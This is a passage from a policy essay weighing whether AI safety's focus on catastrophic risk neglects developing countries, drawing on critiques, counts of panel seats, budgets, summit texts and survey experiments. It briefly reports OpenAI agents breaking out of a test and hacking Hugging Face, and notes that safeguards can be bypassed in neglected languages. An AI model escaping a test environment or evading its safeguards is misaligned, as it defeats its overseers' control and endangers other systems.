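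Okolo's word "speculative" is also less accurate now than when she used it in February 2025. About seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. That incident doesn't show that extinction is likely, but researchers no longer have to rely on thought experiments to study how people lose control of an AI system.

Ee and Kraprayoon offer a reason for including more countries that should appeal even to someone who cares only about frontier risk. Leaving out Southeast Asia makes safety tests worse for everyone. Criminal networks in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos run scam centres with hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them trafficked, and took an estimated $3.5 billion from Americans in 2023. To estimate how much a new model would help these networks, an evaluator needs to know how they work and what limits them now. Local languages also matter, because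 a user can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that its developers neglected.

Segun and colleagues also want a broader agenda, but their work complicates the argument about definitions. They organise their African risks under three headings from the International AI Safety Report 2025, a scientific review: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Job loss and environmental damage fit under the last heading, so a prominent definition of AI risk already had room for much of what they wanted to add. The narrowing seems to happen later, when institutes and funders choose which risks to test for and which research to fund. If so, the problem is easier to fix, because an institute can add a test without first settling what "safety" means.

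A wide definition also has drawbacks. If "safety" covers pathogens, electronic waste and control over data, a small institute cannot do all of it well and may spread its experts thinly. LaForge's contribution shows how far the term can stretch. He writes that rich countries worry mostly about misuse, whereas developing countries worry more about "missed use", meaning lost chances to improve farming, health and education. A government should count those losses when it considers a restriction, but calling them a safety risk is less helpful, because every delay to any product would then count as a danger. LaForge himself asks for misuse and missed use to be given equal weight.

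Harms left out of a narrow definition of AI safety can still receive attention in other fields, such as data protection, labour law or human rights. Levy Daniel described bills in Latin America that already require impact assessments and transparency, though she found most of them too vague for companies to know what to do. She made an exception for Brazil's bill, which followed three years of discussion. Whether the narrow definition hurts anyone therefore depends on how much money and political attention these other fields receive, which the Brookings analysis doesn't measure.

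Segun and colleagues have the most developed alternative. Their plan has five parts:

- a human rights approach that puts the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI Safety Institute that would test local models and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones
- public education about AI
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages
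- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

They call frontier risks "universal" but expect the effects to be unequal, and they discuss autonomous weapons and terrorists' use of AI at some length. This makes it hard to believe that only Western researchers worry about these risks.

The early warning system deserves more scrutiny than it receives in the paper. It would scan social media, messaging and radio in real time. The paper also says that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and such a leader could use the system to find critics. The system might do harm even if it identified every deepfake correctly, as we would expect from Orembo's argument.

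### Whose values define a catastrophe

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from inside. They worked at centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk, which usually means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, wrote that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" built on three beliefs:

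- Transhumanism holds that exploring technologically enhanced forms of life is valuable.
- Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, partly by bringing more happy people into existence.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some decisions, effects on the far future should outweigh effects on people alive today.

Together these beliefs could lead a donor to rank a tiny reduction in extinction risk above ending poverty. Cremer and Kemp cite one low estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth in the future. If that is right, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, which is more than the number of people now alive.

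The beliefs also affect what counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe as including a future that many people would call a success, in which humanity lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress.

From this they argue:

1. The field's most influential definitions and priorities rest on the techno-utopian approach.
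2. Few people share its values.
3. While both the facts and the values are uncertain, it is dangerous to let a small group decide which risks matter most and which risks to take in reducing them.
4. So the field should include a wider range of people and views, and the public should have a say in its policy proposals.

They point out that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires fund much of it. They were not writing specifically about the Global South, but the argument readily applies to it.

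The description of the field may have been more accurate in its early years. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, Beard and Torres describe the first of three "waves" as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. But Cremer and Kemp (2024), in a later version of *Democratising Risk*, still call that approach dominant. Many researchers accept at least part of the criticism. A group who met at a workshop in May 2023 wrote in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that the field had not yet achieved the pluralism it needed.

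The evidence that few people share these values is thin. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were men. Neither measured public opinion, let alone in Nigeria or Bangladesh. Their conclusion is probably still right, because the full combination of beliefs is unusual. They also call for more surveys.

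Even so, a claim's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, and the claim still has to be judged on the evidence. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that representativeness "says nothing" about whether the beliefs are right or wrong, so people who use their work to dismiss catastrophic risk altogether go further than they did. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises similar dismissals, including an editorial in *Nature* and a second piece that traced the idea of existential risk from AI to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture".

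The best reply to Cremer and Kemp doesn't depend on the disputed values. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. They assume that each such event would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so an average person's risk of dying in one is about 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1%, per decade. For Americans, that is about ten times the risk of dying in a car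 accident.

People who don't care about the year 1,000,000 can still want protection from a 1% chance of dying. Shulman and Thornley also concede that many people reject the longtermist premise and that a policy built on it would be democratically unacceptable.

Their argument doesn't need the unusual values, but it still relies on estimates from much the same small group. Cremer and Kemp had already objected that Ord's figure for AI relied on a questionable survey of machine learning researchers, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates their most speculative. If the risk from AI were 1% rather than 10%, the combined risk for the century would fall from 17% to about 9%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that doubts about AI catastrophe would make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. New evidence of danger would have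 the opposite effect. Both arguments depend on probabilities, which a critic in Nairobi can contest as well as one in Oxford.

Shulman and Thornley's main example is the United States. The calculation could look different in poor countries, because standard cost-benefit analysis values a reduction in risk by what people would pay for it, and people there cannot pay as much. But the companies that build frontier models and those companies' governments would pay for most of the testing, so Malawi could support strict testing in California without taking money from its own hospitals.

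Concentrated funding could still distort the estimates. *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post announcing the paper, reported that senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of this research. The post left open whether the fear was justified, and several people who made funding decisions replied publicly that such criticism would not count against anyone. The episode suggests that some researchers expected donors to punish dissent, but it is weak evidence that donors did. If researchers hold back their doubts, published estimates of the danger may be too high.

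The argument about remedies holds up best. Cremer and Kemp grant that most people would want to avoid extinction, but people who agree on that can disagree sharply about how to do it. They object to Bostrom's discussion of global surveillance to protect against dangerous technologies, because an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They also complained in 2021 that leading writers recommended research on safe advanced AI and gave little thought to delaying or stopping its development. That criticism is now partly out of date, since calls to "pace" frontier AI were common enough by September 2026 for Pakistan's foreign minister to respond to them. Yet a slowdown would also burden people who had no part in choosing it, and whether it needs their consent is a question of political theory.

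Cremer and Kemp's most useful point for the wider objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's values, is their claim that the field tends to treat risk as if it consisted only of hazards, such as a pathogen or a powerful AI system. Climate scientists also study exposure (who is in harm's way) and vulnerability (how badly the hazard would hurt them). Orembo makes a similar point when she calls risk "relational". An AI-designed virus would probably kill a larger share of people in a country with few hospital beds, so a researcher who studied only the virus would underestimate the danger there. On this view, taking poorer countries seriously could raise the priority of catastrophic risk.

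## Counts of seats, money and policy priorities

Counts of seats support the authorship claim for the bodies that grew out of the Bletchley summit, but support it much less for UN bodies. Counts of money and policy priorities give little support to the priority claim.

### Who has a seat

The network of AI safety institutes has the narrowest membership. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They cover 35 countries if each EU state is counted separately, and Kenya is the only one that almost everyone would call developing. Latin America and South Asia have no member. India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025 but is not on the list.

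The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, draws on a wider group. For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), 29 countries and three international organisations each nominated one person to an advisory panel. Nine of the 29 countries belong to the Global South on almost any definition: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Including China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates would bring the count to 14.

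Those countries have seats on the panel, and could comment in 2026, because Britain invited them to Bletchley in 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice from July 2025, the panel is for the 30 nations invited to Bletchley, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies.

The UN's scientific panel is far more balanced. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 40 people, 21 of them from developing countries, counting China, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Eight are African, a fifth of the panel, which is close to Africa's share of the world's population. South Asia has only two members, though about a quarter of the world's people live there. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Secretary-General proposed the 40 names after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, and no nationality can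 have more than two members. Only China, Germany and the United States have two.

The table also includes China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founding members included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that it had 38 members a month later. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure leaves out China, Singapore, Türkiye and the rich Gulf states.

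| Body | Members | From the Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | 10 | 1 or 2 |
| Safety Report's advisory panel | 29 countries and 3 organisations | 9 to 14 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 people | 16 to 21 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 countries | Most |

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven leading governance initiatives. That count is now a poor measure of participation. The Geneva Dialogue drew 163 countries, and more than 90 endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 2024 count, because attending a two-day meeting is easier than joining an initiative.

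Governments may also face pressure to limit which forums they join. The United States leads an alliance called Pax Silica, which deals with AI, advanced manufacturing and economic security. It has 24 members, and 35 countries have endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. The State Department drafted a letter warning those 35 countries against "duplicative initiatives". The letter was undated and the department had not sent it as of mid-August, according to The Next Web, which first ran the article on China's alliance. If Washington sends it, a government that joined several forums to gain a voice might have to leave some of them.

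### What a seat is worth

The United States has no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, but this does not mean it has little influence over frontier AI. Nor does having a nominee show that a country has much influence, since Bengio and colleagues explain that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writers had full discretion over the text and used comments where they saw fit.

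The 2026 edition lists 33 writers besides Bengio, who chaired the work. Nearly all work at institutions in North America or Europe. The clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. None has a listed employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, though some may have grown up in poorer countries. The list of writers is still better evidence for the authorship claim than the list of nominees, because the writers chose the wording.

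The UN panel's balance by nationality looks less impressive when employers are also considered. Seven of its 21 members from developing countries hold posts at universities in rich countries, such as Princeton and ETH Zurich. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse fills a seat for Ethiopia but runs a Microsoft lab in Kenya. He may well know more about African farming or health than a professor in Addis Ababa, but counting members by nationality doesn't measure that.

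Tadesse is also one of four members whose main job is at a big American technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) alleges that the panel has close links to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN says members must disclose such interests.

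Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. According to him, the developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and the panel ended up independent. Developing countries therefore have a majority of the seats, but their governments don't have the influence over the panel that they wanted.

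It isn't obvious that they should have won. Governments help set the questions for the UN's climate panel and approve its summaries, but Oweke notes that its reports take years and that approval has become harder as climate politics has worsened. A panel that isn't accountable to anyone can at least publish every year.

The panel's first report, released in July 2026, covered seven areas, including health, education, agriculture, jobs, human rights and security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's broader membership doesn't fully explain this range, because the General Assembly had told it to study opportunities as well as risks. Catastrophic risk was still among its concerns. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and his co-chair, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, called the risks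 "too high". Giving more seats to people from developing countries evidently doesn't require dropping catastrophic risk, which had worried governments at Bletchley.

Even a fair distribution of seats might not give countries much power. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that American and Chinese dominance of AI limits other countries' ability to shape its standards and infrastructure, and that better-connected forums cannot offset this, though they could help countries bargain together. To measure influence directly, a researcher would have to compare drafts with final texts to see whose proposals were kept.

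### Where the money goes

Public money for safety testing is concentrated in the same places as the institutes. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023. Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years, Australia A$29.9 million over four, and Singapore S$10 million a year. The American institute got $10 million in 2024. India planned a smaller initial budget of up to 200 million rupees, or roughly $2.4 million. These starting budgets exclude spending by companies and philanthropists, which probably goes to much the same countries.

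The budgets also support the authorship claim, but not the priority claim, because the sums are so small. Converted to dollars, they total perhaps $200 million, most of it spread over several years. Companies invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025 alone, according to a figure quoted in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). Closing every safety institute would free very little money for clinics or electricity in Malawi. It could matter more to people who work on other harms from AI, such as bias or surveillance, if they compete with safety researchers for the same grants.

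Some money does go to African researchers, and a good part of it comes from the Canadian and British governments, which fund a programme called AI4D. Three African members of the UN panel lead university laboratories in the programme, according to IDRC, the Canadian development research agency. AI4D also paid for the Global Index and for Segun and colleagues' plan for an African safety agenda. Western governments have therefore financed some of the best criticism of the Western agenda, which counts against the view that they want to suppress it. But some of the critics could lose the means to continue their work if either government cut its budget.

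### Four summit declarations

The summit texts are a more direct test of the claim about priorities, because each had to cover both safety and development.

| Summit | On catastrophic risk | On development and access |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Support for capacity-building in developing countries and for narrowing the digital divide |
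| Seoul, 2024 | Work on thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons | Inclusivity becomes a goal alongside safety and innovation |
| Paris, 2025 | A note of earlier voluntary safety commitments | Reducing inequalities and helping developing countries build capacity |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Secure and trusted AI as one of seven themes, with voluntary measures led by industry | Several of the other themes, including skills and wider access to computing |

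The governments at Bletchley put catastrophic risk first, but they didn't ignore development. By the Paris summit, development came first, and it still did in New Delhi.

Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, a critical essay on the summits, argues that safety lost ground at Paris mainly because a rich government and rich companies wanted fewer rules. President Trump had just revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, Vice President JD Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation, and companies were lobbying to weaken Europe's AI Act. The essay acknowledges that some commentators saw Paris as a win for development, but these other causes make it too simple to call the outcome a victory for the Global South.

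The essay itself argues that the summits became too weak on safety. It calls for a precautionary approach to AI along with real help for poorer countries, and criticises India for settling for voluntary measures when it could have built a coalition around both. The New Delhi declaration contained neither a binding safety rule nor a binding promise of computing power, so nobody there had to choose between them.

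The wording of the declarations can also mislead about where safety work is happening. By the time safety lost its place at the top of them, it had institutes, staff and a regular scientific report. The report has come to cover fewer topics as the summits have taken on more. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, while the 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They kept labour markets and explained that the UN panel would cover the broader concerns.

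This is the best evidence for the priority claim in any of these counts, because an influential document dropped present harms to make room for frontier risks. But if the UN panel covers those harms equally well, the change is a division of labour. Declarations and reports also can't show what happens in a reader's mind, which has to be studied through experiments.

### What African governments emphasise

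If rich countries had passed their fear of catastrophe on to African governments, it should appear in African policy documents. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued from 2023 to 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union, as well as AI strategies and policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union. They read each document in full and rated how much it emphasised development and how much it emphasised safety.

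All 14 strategies got the top rating for development. Their safety ratings varied much more:

- High: Nigeria and Morocco
- Medium-high: Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the African Union
- Medium: South Africa
- Low: Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania

The speeches were similar, except that Morocco's rated only medium on development. Some governments were more cautious in their strategies than in their speeches. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium-high on safety but its speeches rated low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Nigeria's speeches also scored lower than its strategy, which includes a formal scheme for assessing risks, so Vice President Shettima's refusal to surrender to "paranoia" seems a little less representative of his government.

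Iluobe and Selvan also divided safety risks into two kinds. "Proximate" risks are near-term risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural" risks take longer to appear and are harder for one country to manage. Examples are a few companies or states gaining too much power, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. African governments wrote mostly about proximate risks and said little about structural ones.

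The boundary between these categories is unclear. Kenya's strategy discusses the power of platforms and "data colonialism", which sound fairly structural, and an AI-assisted pandemic fits neither category well. The study is therefore better evidence that African governments neglect long-term risks than that they neglect catastrophic risks in general.

The study has other limits, most of which Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge. The collection of speeches is small, covers only occasions when AI was a central subject, and leaves out some documents because of language. Governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can carry out. The ratings are judgments, and Iluobe and Selvan report no check on whether a second reader would have given the same ones. A difference between medium and medium-high is therefore weak evidence, but it seems very unlikely that a second reader would have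 reversed the main result.

The obvious explanation is that safety is a luxury good, which governments pursue only once they have met more basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in this but offer two replies. First, the most important risks for Africa are immediate. Disinformation, surveillance and job loss are already occurring there, and dependence on foreign technology is growing. Second, the trade-off between safety and opportunity isn't inevitable. Optimistic talk about catching up makes safety look like an obstacle, and large technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent.

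The first reply is reasonable, but it mostly defends attention to the proximate risks, which African governments already discuss. Someone could accept it and still put off thinking about loss of control for ten years. The later point about lock-in is stronger. Governments are choosing infrastructure, standards and suppliers today, and those choices will be expensive to undo, so a country that waits until it is rich may find that others have already made the decisions. The second reply needs more evidence, since the study doesn't trace any African policy to a company's influence.

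Iluobe and Selvan agree with the authorship claim and complain that others are building the rules for advanced AI without much African input. But they think African governments should respond by paying more attention to long-term risk, which is nearly the opposite of the priority claim.

### Rules in 135 countries

The Global Index on Responsible AI is much broader. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa produces it from data collected by local researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions. The researchers answered up to 382 questions about laws, policies, government programmes and civil society, and reviewers checked the evidence. The second edition covers November 2023 to September 2025, so it misses the past year.

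Adams and colleagues conclude that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harm to people. About 30 countries adopted their first framework (a law, policy or strategy) on safety and security between the two editions. Much of this concerns robustness, reliability and protection from system failure or misuse. Only 49 countries have a framework on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier, and only 29 of those have acted on it.

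The index's "technical safety" category covers more than catastrophic risk. It would include a rule that a hospital's software must work reliably, so the category's growth does not confirm the priority claim. Technical safety also did not grow at the expense of everything else. Over the same period, 29 countries adopted their first framework on gender equality and AI, almost as many as for safety. One law, the EU's AI Act, counts towards both.

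The index's other figures suggest a different rival for governments' attention:

| Subject | Countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 58% |
| AI literacy | 53% |
| Retraining workers | 53% |
| Children's rights | 41% |
| AI-assisted misinformation and violence | 36% |
| Protecting workers | 29% |
| Environmental effects | 27% |
| Disclosing the government's own AI systems | 18% |

Governments are much keener to train people for an AI economy than to protect them in it. Seventy-two countries have a framework on retraining workers, but only 39 have one on labour protection. Neither training nor AI literacy has much to do with catastrophic risks such as pandemics or loss of control. If something is crowding out protection from present harms, the wish to develop quickly is at least as likely a cause as the fear of catastrophe.

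Poorer countries are also adopting rules faster than the objection might suggest. The average Global South country covered 2.5 of the index's 17 policy subjects in the first edition and 4.7 in the second, while the Global North average rose from 8.2 to 11.1. But 78% of the South's coverage is non-binding, compared with 42% of the North's. Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation and wrote one of the forewords, attributes this more to weak bargaining power than to a lack of legal skill, because a country struggles to regulate a technology it depends on and can't replace.

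Some present harms come from governments. The researchers found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The list includes Britain, Germany and the United States as well as China, India and Uganda. It probably omits some of the worst offenders, because journalists and campaigners can expose surveillance more easily in open countries than in closed ones.

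## Experiments on whether talk of catastrophe displaces other concerns

The priority claim depends on the idea that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out other concerns. Newspapers have limited space, governments have limited money and diplomats have limited time, so whatever they give to catastrophic risk must come from something else. Critics say it comes from development and present harms.

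Scarcity alone doesn't show that spending on catastrophic risks comes at the expense of other AI concerns. If a government spends an extra $10 million on testing frontier models, it could take the money from its work on biased software, but it could also take it from roads or subsidies for AI companies, or borrow it. Anyone who claims that one priority displaced another has to show whose funding was cut.

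Talk of catastrophe could displace other concerns in people's minds, if a voter who reads about extinction stops caring about surveillance. It could also displace them in institutions, if officials give catastrophe the funding or agenda time even though nobody's opinions have changed. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes an institutional argument, that narratives about AI risk shape agendas, funding priorities and regulation. The objection from the Global South is also mostly about institutions, but most of the experimental evidence is about individual attitudes.

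Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the general argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. As they reconstructed it, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet, and these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

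They found most of the links weak. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about catastrophe. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the argument predicts. They concede that some trade-offs probably exist. Their political examples are mostly American, though, and one co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

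### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test of whether talk of AI catastrophe displaces other concerns in people's minds. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited in May, and 4,800 Americans recruited in June, and nobody took part twice.

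The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read about catastrophe from AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone. The fourth group read nothing.

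Participants then rated a range of outcomes. In February they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be able to cause, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

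The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference that large, after a correction for running many tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
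| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

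The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not reliably make them less worried about present harms. Six of the seven results on present harms went up, though only one increase was clearly more than chance. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe and about equal in impact.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A critic would predict such a fall, since job loss may seem less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. But it did not recur in the June experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every outcome instead of one per category. A rough calculation from the published P values suggests that, in June, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points was unlikely on any of the three ten-point ratings of present harms. This is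 fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make Americans care much less about present harms.

The experiments don't show that displacement never happens. In the University of Zurich article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

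### What brief exposure leaves open

The experiments were run in two rich countries, and participants answered after reading a handful of headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect. By 2024 many people in the comparison group had probably already seen warnings about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more warnings.

The rating scales are a bigger problem, because a participant can give every risk nine out of ten, while a finance minister has to choose what to fund. The main ratings also compared catastrophe with AI's present harms, whereas Nigeria's vice president was talking about health care, farming and schools. After reading the headlines, someone could be just as worried about biased software but less interested in paying for clinics. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important other societal issues were, but their article concentrates on the AI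 ratings.

The experiments didn't test officials, funders or the people who draft summit agendas, so critics can accept the results and keep their main complaint. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which appeared about eight months after the Zurich article, still claims that fear of existential risk diverts policy attention and funding. Opinion experiments can't refute that claim, but supporting it would require budget figures. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also concludes that the Zurich results count against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

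There seems to be no direct replication yet, and no similar experiment in a developing country. The closest study is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Overall, they chose rules that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first.

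That preference was strongest in the three rich countries, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. So people in the poorer countries leaned more towards innovation than people in the rich ones, as a defender of the priority claim might expect, but they didn't prefer it to safety in any of those countries. The survey is weak evidence about attitudes to catastrophe because "safety" included protection from job loss and police surveillance. It doesn't test displacement either, because respondents didn't read a warning about catastrophe before answering.

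### Which warnings move people

If catastrophe crowds out other subjects because it is more gripping, people should choose messages about it over messages about other subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition.

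Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came third, with a modest score. Messages about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist accounted for much of the low score for mental health.

This makes it hard to believe that extinction draws the American public's attention away from everything else. The result for weapons also suggests that people respond differently to different catastrophes. But a message that is less popular with voters than others could still win over a small group of ministers or donors, and the objection is about their attention.

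Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and communications organisations, want the public to demand rules against catastrophic risk, and they recommend talking about jobs and children to build that demand. This is nearly the opposite of what critics fear, since it would use present harms to promote action on catastrophe. It could still set back efforts to address present harms if the campaign wins support by talking about jobs and then uses that support for rules that do nothing for workers.

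News coverage ranks these risks in a similar order. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles that mentioned negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered societal risks, such as job loss and political deception, while 7.2% covered existential risks. African outlets gave a smaller share of their coverage to existential risk than outlets in any other region, and a larger share to societal risk.

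The sample included only English-language articles, and the AI model that sorted them put about 15% of a test sample in plainly wrong categories. The gap between 50% and 7% is too large for such errors to explain easily. Environmental harm received only 1.9%, so critics concerned about data centres' water use can fairly say that journalists neglect it, but the figures don't show that talk of catastrophe displaced it.

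### Attention can fall while worry does not

Psychologists have studied the same question with other dangers. One hypothesis is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear drives out old ones. A related hypothesis is that only attention is finite. Researchers had a chance to distinguish between the two during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a major new danger suddenly arose alongside climate change.

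Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. Their views on how serious climate change was barely changed, but the share of British tweets mentioning "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that attention to climate change also fell across the United States, Italy and China as COVID-19 rose, but worry about it did not.

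The distinction between concern and attention matters for the priority claim because a summit agenda limits which subjects get attention. The pandemic studies suggest that a subject can lose much of its place in public discussion while people remain just as concerned about it, so the Zurich results are compatible with crowding out at summits.

People who pay less attention to a risk might also eventually worry less about it. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth tackling. Risks that people weren't paying attention to seemed less important.

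There is also some evidence that worry itself can be displaced. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, compared surveys of residents of the Chinese city of Nanjing from before the pandemic (2018–19) and during it (2022). Residents saw air pollution as less of a risk in the second survey. The air had become cleaner, but estimated exposure did not explain the change. However, different people answered the two surveys, and the first was in person while the second was online, so the pandemic may not fully explain the change either.

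Liu and colleagues also looked at a worldwide poll that asked people to name the greatest risk in their daily lives. In low-income countries, mentions of environmental risks fell the most between 2019 and 2021, but mentions of health risks did not rise. The researchers suggest that people there were more worried about income, food and safety. If so, results from Americans and Britons may be a poor guide to how people in Malawi would respond to a new danger.

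### The complement hypothesis

Under the complement hypothesis, worry about one AI risk instead raises worry about others. Psychologists have a more general version, in which fear of one danger increases fear of others. The common source of AI dangers is a further reason to expect this effect. For example, someone who learns that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test might also trust an automated welfare system less.

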